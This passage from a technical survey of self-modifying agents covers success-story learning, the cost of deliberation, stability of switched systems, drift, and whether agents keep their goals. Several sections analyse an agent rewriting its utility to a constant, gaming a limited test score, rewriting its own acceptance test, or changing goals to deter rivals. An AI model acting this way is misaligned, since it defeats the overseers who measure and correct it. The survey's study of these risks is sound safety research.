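2. From time to time the agent runs a test. If the stack contains no tag, it adds one, recording the current time t and the total reward so far, R(t).
3. If there is a tag, the agent calculates its reward per unit of time since the newest tag, and compares this with the figure since the tag before it (or since the start of its life, if there is only one).
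4. If the newer figure is higher, the changes stay and the agent adds a new tag.
5. Otherwise the agent restores the values saved since the newest tag, deletes that tag, and repeats the test on what is left.

After every test, the surviving tags at times t₁, t₂ and so on satisfy

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < [R(t) − R(t₂)]/(t − t₂) < …

For example, suppose an agent earns a reward of 10 in its first 100 steps, then adds a tag and makes change A. It earns 30 in the next 100 steps. The agent keeps A because its reward per step is 0.3 since A, compared with 0.2 over its whole life. It then adds another tag, makes change B and earns 25 in the next 100 steps. Its reward per step is now 0.25 since B, 0.275 since A and 0.217 over its whole life. The agent undoes B because the rate since B is lower than the rate since A, even though it is above the lifetime average. It then repeats the test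 for A and keeps it, because 0.275 is higher than 0.217.

Two features of the measure make it suitable for self-modification. It counts the time the agent spends learning and testing, so a slow learning procedure must lead to enough extra reward to make up for that time. The reward since a change also includes any reward from later changes, so the agent can keep a change because it made later improvements possible.

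Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the success-story algorithm in a 23-by-23 maze, where an agent searched for short programs that would take it from the start to each goal. The agent modified itself by raising the probability of instructions that had appeared in successful programs. It began with four goals and received another, harder one after every ten rounds, up to seven. Across the four rounds that introduced a new set of goals, a search without learning took 39.4 million steps, and the self-modifying search took 980,000. Over all 40 rounds, the self-modifying search took 1.82 million steps, and adding the success-story algorithm cut this to 873,000. The run with the algorithm ended with 63 changes in force, compared with 996 in the run without it.

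The researchers use the fifth and sixth goals to explain the gain. After solving the fifth, the agent too strongly favoured the shortest program for it, but the sixth needed a rather different program. As time passed without enough new reward, the algorithm undid some of the earlier changes, and the search became flexible again.

Most of the saving came from learning itself. Over the whole run, the algorithm added a factor of about two when each method used its best learning rate. Its effect on robustness was more striking. With it, the agent solved every task at all 95 learning rates tried, whereas only small rates worked without it. But undoing changes did not remove all traces of old tasks. Agents that wiped their learned probabilities before each new set of goals needed fewer steps in the last round of each set (6,230 in total, against 9,920), although they took longer overall.

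In the maze, the procedure that adjusted the probabilities was fixed. In other experiments, Schmidhuber and colleagues let the agent change this procedure by giving it an instruction that alters the probabilities of instructions, including its own. Two such agents had to fetch keys and open doors for each other. At first they reached the goal about once every 300,000 steps. After 130,000 trials they needed one-sixtieth as many steps, averaged over four simulations. Several variants of Q-learning could not solve the task. But that comparison does not isolate the benefit of changing the learning procedure, and the researchers say it is hard to tell how much such a system learns to modify itself better.

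The algorithm doesn't guarantee fast improvement or the best policy. It works only if the environment allows lasting gains and the agent can achieve them with the actions it has. If rewards keep falling whatever the agent does, every change looks bad. A useless change can also survive because the environment happened to start giving higher rewards after it.

The algorithm would not help the tracking agent either. Suppose the reward is minus the squared error of the estimate and the noise variance is 1. The agent received about −81 in the step before it first doubled its rate. Long afterwards, at a rate of 1, it receives about −1 per step, so the doublings pass the test. The old rate of 0.1 would now give about −0.05, but the test doesn't show this because it compares the agent's rewards only with its own past rewards, not with what the old rate would give under present conditions.

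The robot agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) works by day, edits itself by night, and tests its edits before adopting them. It wrote many edits and kept one, which it confirmed with an extra run on 256 tasks. After that edit, fewer of its replies began by restating what the user wanted, which had often pushed them past the length limit. Episodes then used about 8% fewer tokens (the units of text a language model produces), or 57,000 fewer over the 48 episodes of a task. Whether such an edit is worth the night's work depends on how many tasks the agent still has to do.

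### When thinking costs time

An agent can also lose by deliberating too much. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe the usual way of accounting for this: the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the deliberation. They cite a training method for language models by De Sabbata and colleagues, which rewards a chain of reasoning by

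log(probability of the right answer with the reasoning / probability without it) − γ · (number of tokens)

where γ is the price of a token. With γ = 0.001, 400 tokens of reasoning that raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 earn 0.59 − 0.40 = 0.19. On an easier problem, where the same 400 tokens raise it from 0.9 to 0.95, they lose 0.35. Models trained this way learned to reason briefly on easy problems and at length on hard ones.

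Godara and Alemán deal with an agent that does not know in advance how its environment pays. Their framework is the meta-BAMDP, short for meta Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. The agent's state has three parts: the state of the environment, the agent's beliefs about how it works, and a "planning-belief" that records how far the agent has thought ahead. A physical action can change all three. A computational action costs c and changes only the planning-belief. Whenever the agent acts physically, it must take the action that looks best according to its current plan. With the environment's state left out, the best achievable value is

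V(b, b̃) = max { value of acting now, max over computations of [ −c + V(b, b̃′) ] }

where b is the belief, b̃ the planning-belief and b̃′ the planning-belief after one more computation.

Take a choice between two levers with ten pulls left, where each pull pays 1 or 0. The first lever has paid five times out of nine and the second is untried. If all payout rates were equally likely at the start, the expected payout of a lever is (successes + 1)/(pulls + 2), or 6/11 for the first and 1/2 for the second. Without thinking ahead, the agent sticks with the first lever and expects 10 × 6/11 = 5.45. One computation lets it consider trying the second lever and then staying with whichever looks better. A success would raise the second lever's expected payout to 2/3, and a failure would send the agent back to the first. The expected total is

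1/2 + 9 × (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 6/11) = 5.95

The computation is therefore worth 0.5, and the agent should do it if c is less than 0.5. With only two pulls left, it is worth 1/66, or about 0.015.

Godara and Alemán prove that in such lever problems, an optimal agent thinks only if doing so changes its next action. Thinking that matters only later can wait, and many of the situations it would prepare for will never arise. The theorem makes the simplifying assumption that thinking is penalized but uses up none of the remaining rounds, so an agent facing a deadline might still benefit from thinking in advance.

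In simulations of two-lever tasks, agents with a higher c earn less, explore less and do their thinking earlier in the task. Psychologists have observed similar behavior in people under time pressure or mental load, though the comparison is qualitative.

Deciding whether to think also takes thought, which creates a regress. Godara and Alemán acknowledge that the meta-problem is at least as hard as the original one, and the number of possible partial plans grows exponentially with the number of rounds. They simplify the problem by allowing one computation per step, and find the same results with looser limits. They don't address how an agent would arrive at the optimal policy, so their model gives a standard for judging deliberation but no efficient way to meet it.

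In the common form, a computation of this kind changes m but not the parameter p. The same trade-off applies to changing p, except that a better p can help at every later step. A search for a better p can therefore justify more computation when the agent has many steps left.

### Does the agent have to run its own improvement loop?

In all these models except Schmidhuber and colleagues' second set of experiments, a designer has fixed the way the agent improves. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue that this will not do for agents that are supposed to keep improving across many domains. They divide the control of learning into three parts:

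- Metacognitive knowledge is what the agent knows about its own abilities, the demands of tasks and the available ways of learning.
- Metacognitive planning decides what to learn next and how.
- Metacognitive evaluation measures progress and judges whether the chosen way of learning is working.

Metacognition is intrinsic if the agent itself makes the decisions about its learning as it learns, and extrinsic if people or a mechanism they designed make them. STaR, a method for training language models to reason, is largely extrinsic. The model trains on its own solutions that reached the right answer, but the designers chose both the problems and the training procedure. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, keeps track of its skills and picks its next task, but always learns new skills in the same way.

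Liu and van der Schaar name two situations in which a fixed, human-designed loop fails. The first is when the tasks change. A loop that depends on checking final answers may work for mathematics but be useless for fine motor skills. The second is when the loop no longer suits the agent's growing abilities. If a model's ability to produce answers improves faster than its ability to check them, a loop that relies on the model's checks gradually stops working.

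These are real weaknesses, but only of particular loops. The homeostat's second loop was fixed and had no self-knowledge, yet it coped with a glass fibre that Ashby had not planned for. It is limited by the time its search takes. People can also redesign a loop when the tasks change, though Liu and van der Schaar object that this takes repeated human effort. Both objections are about time or effort, so they support the claim that intrinsic metacognition is useful. They could support the claim that it is necessary only if every alternative took too much time or effort to be practical, as search does in a homeostat with a hundred units.

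The second situation may also count against intrinsic metacognition, because an agent that cannot tell which of its answers are right will probably struggle to tell which of its learning methods are good. Liu and van der Schaar concede that language models often misjudge their own abilities, describe their case studies as preliminary, and call for systematic comparisons. STaR and Voyager differ in so many ways that comparing their results cannot isolate the effect of who controls the learning.

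*SelfSearch* (2026) offers a more direct comparison. Its coding agents revise their own tools and instructions over several generations, and each revised agent carries out the next revision. In one variant, the original agent made all the revisions. Average success on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, fell by 1.7 percentage points with a GPT model and by 2.9 with a DeepSeek model. With GPT, one of the lines of descent did slightly better when the original agent made the revisions. Removing the records of earlier revisions lowered average success by similar amounts, 2.1 points with GPT and 2.9 with DeepSeek.

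This evidence suggests that letting the reviser improve is useful but far from essential. The test does not settle the whole dispute, because even the fixed reviser was a language-model agent that read the records and decided what to change. It had much of what Liu and van der Schaar call metacognition and lacked only the ability to improve it.

Liu and van der Schaar favour sharing the work between the agent and humans. An agent left alone might get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from what people want, while constant human supervision would slow it down. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a system that divides the work in roughly this way. When the agent edits its harness, it first records which tasks it expects the edit to fix, then checks the prediction and stores the result for later rounds. A separate evaluation measures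 whether the edits also help with tasks that the agent did not use to choose them.

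## Does repeated self-modification settle down?

The tracking agent reaches its target of 10 and then stops changing if its readings are exact and its learning rate is capped at 1. Its final state is a fixed point, which means another step leaves it unchanged. An agent's behaviour is bounded if its state stays within a fixed range, and it converges if its state gets ever closer to a single value. A bounded agent might not converge, because it could swing between 9 and 11 forever.

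### Contractions and Lyapunov functions

If the agent keeps its rate at 0.1, each step brings any two estimates closer together. Estimates of 0 and 4 become 1 and 4.6, so the distance between them falls from 4 to 3.6. A rule F that shrinks every distance in this way is a contraction:

distance(F(x), F(y)) ≤ k · distance(x, y), with k < 1

A contraction converges to the same fixed point from every starting state. If the first step has length d, later steps have lengths of at most kd, k²d and so on, so the total movement is at most d/(1 − k). Here d is 1 and k is 0.9, so the bound is 10, which is exactly the distance to the target. A contraction cannot have two fixed points, because a step would leave the distance between them unchanged instead of shrinking it.

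Self-modifying agents rarely have this guarantee. If the capped agent's estimate starts at 0, it ends at 10 with a rate of 1. If the estimate starts at 10, the error is zero and the rate stays at 0.1. A contraction ends in the same state wherever it starts, so the full agent, including its rate, is not a contraction under any measure of distance. The same is true of any agent whose final parameters depend on its history. For an agent that edits text or code, a useful measure of distance is also hard to find, since deleting the word "not" can reverse an instruction.

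Using a Lyapunov function requires less. This is a score that is zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step. In discrete time, proofs usually require it to fall by at least a fixed fraction, since otherwise it could level off above zero. The squared error is a Lyapunov function for the capped agent, because each step multiplies it by (1 − η)², which is at most 0.81 for any rate η from 0.1 to 1. The estimate therefore converges even while the agent is changing its rate.

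An acceptance rule can also make self-modification settle down. If an agent accepts only changes that raise a certain score, and the score cannot exceed 1, the score must converge. If the agent can reach only finitely many versions of itself, the changes must also stop, because it can never return to an earlier one. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a paper on coding agents, distinguishes between fixed and growing sets of reachable changes. Gains dwindle if the set stays fixed and quality has a ceiling, and only a set that keeps growing can prevent this. The set can grow even when the model's weights are frozen, because a coding agent can write itself a new debugging tool.

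The score can also converge to a disappointing value. An agent that starts at 0.5 and gains 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.025, and so on, improves forever without passing 0.7.

### The tracking agent without its cap

Suppose the tracking agent may double its rate without limit. The first four steps go as before, and then the estimate runs away.

| Step | Error | Average m' | Rate used | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
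| 5 | 0.86 | 3.29 | 1.6 | 10.52 |
| 6 | −0.52 | 1.90 | 3.2 | 8.86 |
| 7 | 1.14 | 1.52 | 6.4 | 16.16 |
| 8 | −6.16 | 3.84 | 12.8 | −62.67 |

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − η, so the error shrinks only if the rate η is between 0 and 2. A rate of 1.6 overshoots the target but still cuts the error to 60% of its size. A rate of 3.2 makes the error 2.2 times as large. Larger errors then raise the average, which triggers more doublings.

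This happens because the average error lags behind the latest error. At step 5 the error is already below the threshold of 1, but the average is still 3.29 because it includes the large errors from earlier steps. If the agent used only its latest error, its rate would stay at 1.6 and its estimate would converge.

### Switching between stable rules

The uncapped agent ends up with a rule that is unstable by itself. An agent can also diverge when every rule it uses is stable. Suppose an agent has two errors to reduce and two rules for updating them:

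- Rule A has the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5). It halves both errors, then adds twice the old second error to the first.
- Rule B has the transpose, with rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5). It halves both errors, then adds twice the old first error to the second.

The spectral radius of a matrix, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is the long-run factor by which each use of the matrix multiplies the errors. It is 0.5 for each rule, so both errors shrink toward zero under either rule alone. Alternating between the rules makes the errors grow.

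| Steps taken | Rule A only | A and B in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (2, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) |
| 2 | (2, 0.25) | (1, 4.25) |
| 3 | (1.5, 0.125) | (9, 2.125) |
| 4 | (1, 0.0625) | (4.5, 19.06) |

Rule A temporarily enlarges the first error. If the agent switches to rule B at that moment, rule B feeds the enlarged error back into the second error. The product of the two matrices has a spectral radius of 4.49, so alternating between the rules multiplies the errors by 4.49 every two steps in the long run. Each rule has its own Lyapunov function, but the two rules cannot share one.

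Conversely, a switched system may be stable even if some or all of its parts are unstable, as *Stability of bimodal planar linear switched systems* (2021) notes. For example, one rule might double the first of two errors and cut the second to a tenth, while another does the opposite. Alternating between them multiplies both errors by 0.2 every two steps.

To test whether every order of switching is safe, we can look at the joint spectral radius, the fastest long-run growth per step that any order can produce. For rules A and B, it is easy to find and equals √4.49, or about 2.12. But Blondel and Tsitsiklis proved in 2000 that no algorithm can determine, for every finite set of rational matrices, whether the joint spectral radius exceeds 1. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) extends this result to pairs of matrices with only positive entries. Engineers can still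 prove particular sets safe or restrict when the system may switch.

### Waiting between changes

One restriction is a minimum dwell time, the number of steps an agent must keep each rule before switching again. According to a theorem in the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), if every rule is linear and stable, a long enough dwell time always makes switching safe. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2017) gives the intuition that each switch may add energy to the system, and slow switching allows time for that energy to dissipate.

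For rules A and B, the minimum stay is five steps. If the agent switches every four steps, each full cycle multiplies the errors by 1.008 in the long run, so they slowly grow. If it switches every five, the factor is 0.39, so they shrink. Longer stays also work, because five or more steps with either rule always reduce the overall size of the errors (the square root of the sum of their squares) to at most 63% of what it was.

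A looser restriction sets only the average time between switches, so an agent can make several quick changes and then wait. This case needs its own analysis because a time that is long enough for stability as a minimum can be too short as an average. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2024) give a counterexample of this kind in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*.

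An agent can enforce a dwell time through hysteresis, using a different threshold for switching in each direction. In the version that Eslami and Yu analyse, the agent switches one way when a decision score reaches h and back when it reaches −h. If the score never changes faster than M per second, switches are at least 2h/M seconds apart. For example, with thresholds of ±1 and a maximum rate of 0.5 per second, switches are at least four seconds apart.

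The broader remedy is to separate time scales, so that behaviour settles quickly, the parameters change slowly, and each modification responds to the effects of the previous one. Ashby's homeostat had to wait between trials for this reason. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar design for language-model agents, with a fast loop that handles routine disturbances and a slow one that changes the limits when the fast loop keeps failing.

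Suppose the uncapped tracking agent may double its rate only on every third step. The rate then stops at 0.8, and the estimate is within 0.01 of the target after 12 steps, compared with five for the capped version. But if the target jumps by 1,000 instead of 10, the error average stays high for longer, so the rate passes 2 despite the wait and the estimate diverges. A dwell time protects an agent that switches among stable rules, but this agent can also reach unstable ones.

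### Adapting, switching and reconfiguring at once

Eslami and Yu's theorems combine these effects for an agent that steers a physical machine. Their first theorem covers an agent that adapts its parameters and switches between controllers. It assumes that each controller has a Lyapunov function that decays at a rate of at least γ when the parameters stand still. Adaptation may reduce this rate by at most L_θρ, where ρ is the top speed of adaptation and L_θ measures how sensitive the function is to it. Each switch may multiply the value by at most ν. If T is the average time between switches, the machine's state converges exponentially to zero provided that

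γ > L_θ ρ + (ln ν)/T

The theorem assumes that the parameters stay in a bounded set. In the proof, decay over a long time t multiplies the Lyapunov function by e^{−(γ − L_θρ)t}, while about t/T switches multiply it by at most ν^{t/T}. The theorem's condition ensures that the decay outweighs the growth from switching.

A second theorem adds changes of goal, changes of workflow, and delays:

γ > L_θ ρ + L_d κ + β τ + (ln ν_σ)/T_σ + (ln ν_c)/T_c

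Here κ is the top speed at which the goal and other continuously changing design variables move, τ is the total delay, and T_σ and T_c are the average times between controller switches and between workflow changes. Eslami and Yu call this a stability budget. Faster adaptation allows less switching, and an agent that takes longer to think must change itself less often. If separate components control the terms, no single component can check the budget.

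As stated, however, the second theorem's assumptions conflict. The first requires the Lyapunov function to be at least a fixed multiple of the squared size of the whole state, including the parameters and the goal. The second requires the function to keep decaying at rate γ when the parameters and goal stay fixed and only the machine and the agent's memory change. If a parameter stays fixed at 1, the function cannot fall below some positive number under the first assumption, but it must decay to zero under the second. Both assumptions can hold only if the parameters and the goal are already zero.

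One can repair this by letting the function measure only the machine and the memory, as the first theorem does for the machine, and assuming that the parameters and goal stay bounded. The same calculation then shows that the machine and the memory converge, but they converge to the same point whatever the goal is, so the goal can affect only how they get there.

Eslami and Yu also simulate a small system with two controllers, γ = 0.609 and ν = 2.2.

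| Use of the budget | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Left from 0.609 | 0.217 | −4.662 |
| Outcome | Converges | Diverges |

The two runs are too far apart to show where stability ends. In the printed equations, the adapting parameter follows the machine's state but does not affect it, so the runs cannot test for any adverse effects of adaptation either. The value of γ is also doubtful. It is the slowest decay rate of one controller with the delayed term left out, and including that term with zero delay lowers the rate to about 0.10.

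A separate set of simulations measures the boundary directly. With no delay or adaptation, the theory requires at least 1.30 seconds between switches. The simulated boundary is near 1.2 seconds according to the text, but near 1.35 according to a figure caption. A boundary near 1.35 would contradict the guarantee, or at least the constants used, because a system could then diverge even with more than 1.30 seconds between switches. Eslami and Yu describe the second theorem's condition as conservative and admit that its constants may be hard to establish for an agent built on a language model.

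### Failure chances that add up

These results assume that every change respects its limits. If each change instead has an independent chance of 0.001 of going badly wrong, the chance that 1,000 changes all succeed is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

For 10,000 changes it is about 0.00005. If the changes never end, any constant failure chance above zero makes eventual failure certain. The chance of never failing stays positive only if the individual failure chances δ₁, δ₂, … have a finite sum. The product of all the terms (1 − δ_n) is then above zero, provided that no single failure is certain.

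Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, apply this idea to an agent that tests each proposed change against its current version. One of their schedules allows the k-th test an error chance of

δ / [k(k + 1)]

These chances add up to δ. With δ = 0.05, the first test may err with probability 0.025, the second with 0.0083 and the thousandth with 0.00000005. The chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is then at most 0.05. This holds even if the tests are not independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. But each test must be valid given everything that came before it, and the agent must not be able to rewrite the test.

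Stricter tests need more evidence, but the amount rises slowly. Suppose a change raises a score by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the test must have a 90% chance of detecting this. Wu and colleagues give a formula for one standard test, by which about 9,500 comparisons are enough for the first change and about 25,200 for the thousandth.

In one of the paper's simulations, agents that relied on a quick check accepted at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of runs. Agents that used the error budget accepted none in 2,000 runs, but needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. Testing every change at a constant level of 0.05 also produced no errors and used slightly fewer evaluations than the error budget. Each run had only 40 rounds, which may be too few for the budget's shrinking schedule to matter.

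An agent could also avoid all risk by rejecting every change. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) therefore adds a second requirement, that the chances of accepting a safe change have an infinite sum, so that the agent keeps improving. He proves that a gate that classifies changes by their features cannot meet both requirements if safe and unsafe changes overlap sufficiently and the risk falls at least as fast as a power of n, such as 1/n². For example, suppose the features of safe and unsafe changes follow two normal distributions one standard deviation apart. A gate that accepts one in a million unsafe changes then accepts only about 87 in a million safe ones.

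The proof does not cover some slower schedules, such as 1/(n ln² n), and it assumes the gate receives a fixed kind of evidence. Wu and colleagues reach a similar limit for tests whose evidence has bounded strength, and point out that the limit need not apply to a gate that gathers more evidence over time.

### Random and biased drift

Small accepted changes can also add up to a large one without any single failure. Suppose each change moves a trait of the agent, such as its willingness to take risks, up or down by 0.01 at random. The moves partly cancel, so after n changes the typical (root-mean-square) distance from the start is 0.01 × √n. If each change also has a bias of 0.001 in one direction, the bias alone contributes 0.001 × n.

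| Number of changes | Typical random drift | Drift from the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

The bias in each change is only a tenth of the size of a single random move, but after 100 changes its total effect is about as large as that of the random moves, and after that it is larger. An observer who looked at only a few changes would probably miss the bias.

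An acceptance rule that compares each version only with the one before it does not stop small changes from adding up. If the rule allows any move of up to 0.01, an agent can move by 10 in 1,000 steps without breaking it. Comparing each version with the original as well would limit the total change, but it would also block large changes that people might want.

Pulling the agent back toward the original limits drift better than capping the size of each change. If the agent loses a tenth of its accumulated displacement before each new change, the bias pushes it at most 0.001/0.1 = 0.01 from the original, and the random part levels off at about 0.023. Apart from the noise, the pull makes the process a contraction again. These figures are illustrative, though researchers have begun to measure drift in language-model agents.

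### Settling on the wrong goal

A contraction guarantees that an agent will settle, but it may settle on the wrong goal. If a faulty sensor adds 3 to every reading, the tracking agent with a fixed rate of 0.1 converges to 13 as reliably as it would converge to 10 with a working sensor. The squared distance from 13 is then a valid Lyapunov function.

Goal retention means that later versions of an agent pursue the same goal as the first. An agent can have goal retention or stability without the other. The uncapped agent still aims to match the target even as its estimate diverges from it. Wang and colleagues propose a design that could be stable without retaining the original goal. A fast loop keeps a language-model agent's goal within a region, and a slow loop can redraw that region. If the slow loop redraws it badly, the fast loop will hold the agent to the wrong goal just as firmly. Some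 models deliberately let goals change and use metagoals to govern how.

An agent can also get steadily worse by the standard that matters while its measured score rises. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) construct a chain of updates in which every step raises a score based on limited testing and lowers the true score. For example, suppose the tests cover 10 of the 100 tasks that people care about, and each update fixes one tested task but breaks two untested ones. An agent that starts with 5 tested and 80 untested tasks right will have a perfect test score after five updates, but its total will have fallen from 85 tasks right to 80.

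If the agent can change the score itself, it can easily settle down. The chess agent that Everitt and colleagues imagine could replace its utility function with the constant 1. Every history would then get the highest possible score, so no later change could pass an acceptance rule that requires an improvement.

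## Would an agent that can rewrite its goals choose to keep them?

The chess agent would want to replace its utility function with the constant 1 if it judged the change by the new function, which gives every future a perfect score. It would not want to if it used the old function, because that gives a low score to a future in which the agent no longer tries to win.

### Omohundro's argument

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from change. An agent chooses actions for their expected results, and rewriting its goal would affect everything it does afterwards. If it then pursued something else, its present goal would probably go unmet. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its goal, whatever that goal is.

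*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to want to burn them, it would work against its original goal. Omohundro expects a capable agent to study itself carefully before it changes anything. He also expects it to write its goals down explicitly, because later versions will modify themselves too and need to know what they are meant to serve.

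The argument assumes that the agent maximises a utility function. Omohundro defends this assumption by pointing out that others can exploit an agent that doesn't. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it will pay $10 for each move to a city it prefers, it can spend $30 and end up where it started. Omohundro thinks an agent that can inspect its own code will look for such weaknesses and remove them before anyone exploits them.

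He allows for exceptions. An agent might have an odd utility function that refers to itself, such as the total time its stored utility function has the value zero. If storage takes up a lot of an agent's resources, the agent might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use.

An agent that would otherwise keep its goals might change them to deter a rival. Suppose an agent owns 10 units of some resource and a rival can take 6 of them. Retaliating would use up another unit, so under its current utility function the agent would not retaliate, and a rival that knows this will steal. But if the agent rewrites its utility function to value revenge and lets the rival read the new function, the rival leaves it alone. The agent then keeps 10 units instead of 4, so the rewrite is the best choice under the original function. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that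 criminal systems might accept law-abiding terms in their utility functions to avoid imprisonment.

In both cases, the agent changes its goal because someone else will see the change and react to it. Such changes could be common among agents whose owners or trading partners can read their code, although Omohundro regards the exceptions to goal preservation as odd.

### Hibbard's proof

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turns Omohundro's argument into a theorem. In his model, a policy π takes a history h and returns both an action a and the policy π′ that will choose the next action. The value of a policy is

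v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha), where π(h) = (a, π′)

v(π, ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) v(π, hao)

where ρ(o | ha) is the probability that the agent gives to observation o, and the sum runs over all possible observations. The utility function u stays the same throughout, so the agent judges every possible successor by its present goal. Hibbard's agent, π\*, picks the action and next policy with the highest value. If several pairs tie, it keeps its own policy wherever it can.

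Hibbard proves that π\* never changes its policy. If another policy were strictly better after some history, it would have to make a better choice than π\* after some observation. But π\* by definition makes the best choice after every history, so no such policy exists.

The proof assumes that the discount factor is constant. An agent whose discount factor changed over time could disagree with its own later choices, and might rewrite itself to prevent them. The proof also assumes that the environment cannot read or modify the agent's program, so it does not cover the deterrence example.

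Hibbard's result also depends on his rule for ties, under which an agent changes itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues point out that the result shows only that an optimal agent *can* leave itself alone. The same is true of an agent that does not understand the effects of self-modification at all, since it could follow the same rule.

Hibbard argues that the theorem still allows an agent to improve its beliefs. The agent does this by comparing them with past observations, and the model already includes this kind of learning. It can't judge a new way of predicting by looking forward, because it would have to use its old predictions to do so.

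### The Simpleton Gambit

Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, consider environments that can read an agent's code but not change it. They use a thought experiment called the Simpleton Gambit to ask whether an agent would modify itself to its own detriment. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent can get an extremely high reward, but only by making itself unable to do anything except some default action.

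Suppose an agent can earn 0.5 per step by its own efforts, while a simpleton would receive 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted totals are 5 and 10, so the agent should accept the offer to become a simpleton. If the offer is genuine only with probability p, and a cheated simpleton gets nothing, the agent should accept if 10p is more than 5, which means p is above one half. According to the LessWrong entry, an agent that is wrong about the offer will do very badly, because it can no longer act.

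Orseau and Ring compare four types of agent. Only one maximizes reward, so the environment has to offer each type something different. The responses below follow from the utility functions Hibbard gives for the agents.

| Type of agent | What it values | Offer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward over a fixed number of steps | The highest reward at every step | Accepts, unless it could earn as much anyway |
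| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal once, preferably soon | Immediate success | Accepts, because nothing after the goal counts |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | A world that always looks the same | Accepts if its fixed beliefs supply the predictions, but may refuse if its own code must do so |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ending with a history it had thought improbable | More surprising observations than it could find itself | Accepts if a simpleton would still receive them |

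For example, suppose a knowledge-seeking agent could learn the results of ten fair coin flips by experiment. Any particular sequence of ten has a probability of 1 in 1,024. If a simpleton could watch twenty flips, where each sequence has a probability of about one in a million, the agent would rather become the simpleton.

An agent that accepts the gambit keeps its current goal and gives up its intelligence because doing so serves that goal. The gambit works only because the environment can read the agent's code. If the environment could observe only actions, it would have to reward simple behaviour, and an intelligent agent could collect the same reward by acting like a simpleton, without rewriting itself.

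### Three ways to judge a rewrite

Everitt and colleagues model two kinds of change. In policy modification, each action also includes a name for the agent's next policy, such as the text of a program. The model uses names because there are always more possible policies than actions, so some policies have no name.

In utility modification, the agent chooses a new utility function along with its action, and its next version acts optimally according to that function. This gives the agent about as much freedom as policy modification does, because any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 if the latest action is the one the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise.

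The agent can make any modification at any step. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate its powers because if an agent with complete freedom would not misuse that freedom, an agent with fewer options should also be safe.

They also assume that beliefs and utilities are modification-independent. This means that if two histories contain the same actions in the world and the same percepts, the agent gives them the same utility and expects the same things to follow, even if it rewrote itself in only one of them. Designers therefore don't need to build in a penalty for rewriting, which might also discourage useful changes such as faster code that plays the same moves. But the assumption about beliefs rules out the Simpleton Gambit and the deterrence example, in which others respond to the rewrite itself.

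The agent can judge a rewrite in three ways. In the table below, π is the policy the agent is evaluating and u_now is its current utility function. Action *a* installs the policy π_next and the utility function u_next.

| Agent | Value of action *a* after history *h* | Whose goal scores the future | Whose choices it expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[ u_next(hae) + γ V^π(hae) ] | The future agent's | The present policy's |
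| Ignorant | E[ u_now(hae) + γ V^π(hae) ] | The present agent's | The present policy's |
| Realistic | E[ u_now(hae) + γ V^{π_next}(hae) ] | The present agent's | The future policy's |

V is the value of everything that follows. The hedonistic agent calculates it with whichever utility function it will have at each later step, whereas the other two agents use u_now throughout.

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent:

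- **Hedonistic agents rewrite their goals.** A policy that always installs the constant utility 1 is optimal, because it gets the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). This remains true if the agent correctly predicts its future choices, so its mistake is to use the wrong utility function rather than to lack foresight.
- **Ignorant agents are indifferent.** If two policies differ only in the successor they install at one step, they have the same value. (For simplicity, this theorem assumes that the policies also ignore past modifications.) The agent may therefore install a harmful successor by accident.
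- **Realistic agents make only harmless changes.** If the first policy π₁ maximises the realistic value, each later policy π_t chooses actions that are just as good by the original utility function.

In symbols, the last theorem is

Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

for every history h that the agent can actually reach. Q₁ is the realistic value, calculated with the first utility function. To see why it holds, suppose that the agent is considering a successor that would make a worse choice after some percept. The agent's belief gives every percept a probability above zero, so the bad choice lowers the expected value of installing that successor. The agent could do better by keeping its present policy, so installing the successor is not optimal. The same reasoning then applies to each later version in turn.

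### The chess agent's choice

Suppose honest chess gives a utility of 0.5 per step, the discount factor is 0.9, and the rewrite makes the agent's utility constantly 1, after which it stops playing. A utility of 1 per step has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If we ignore the step in which the agent switches, the three agents reason as follows.

| Agent | Value of honest play | Value of the rewrite | Choice | Result by the original utility |
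|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Rewrites | 0 |
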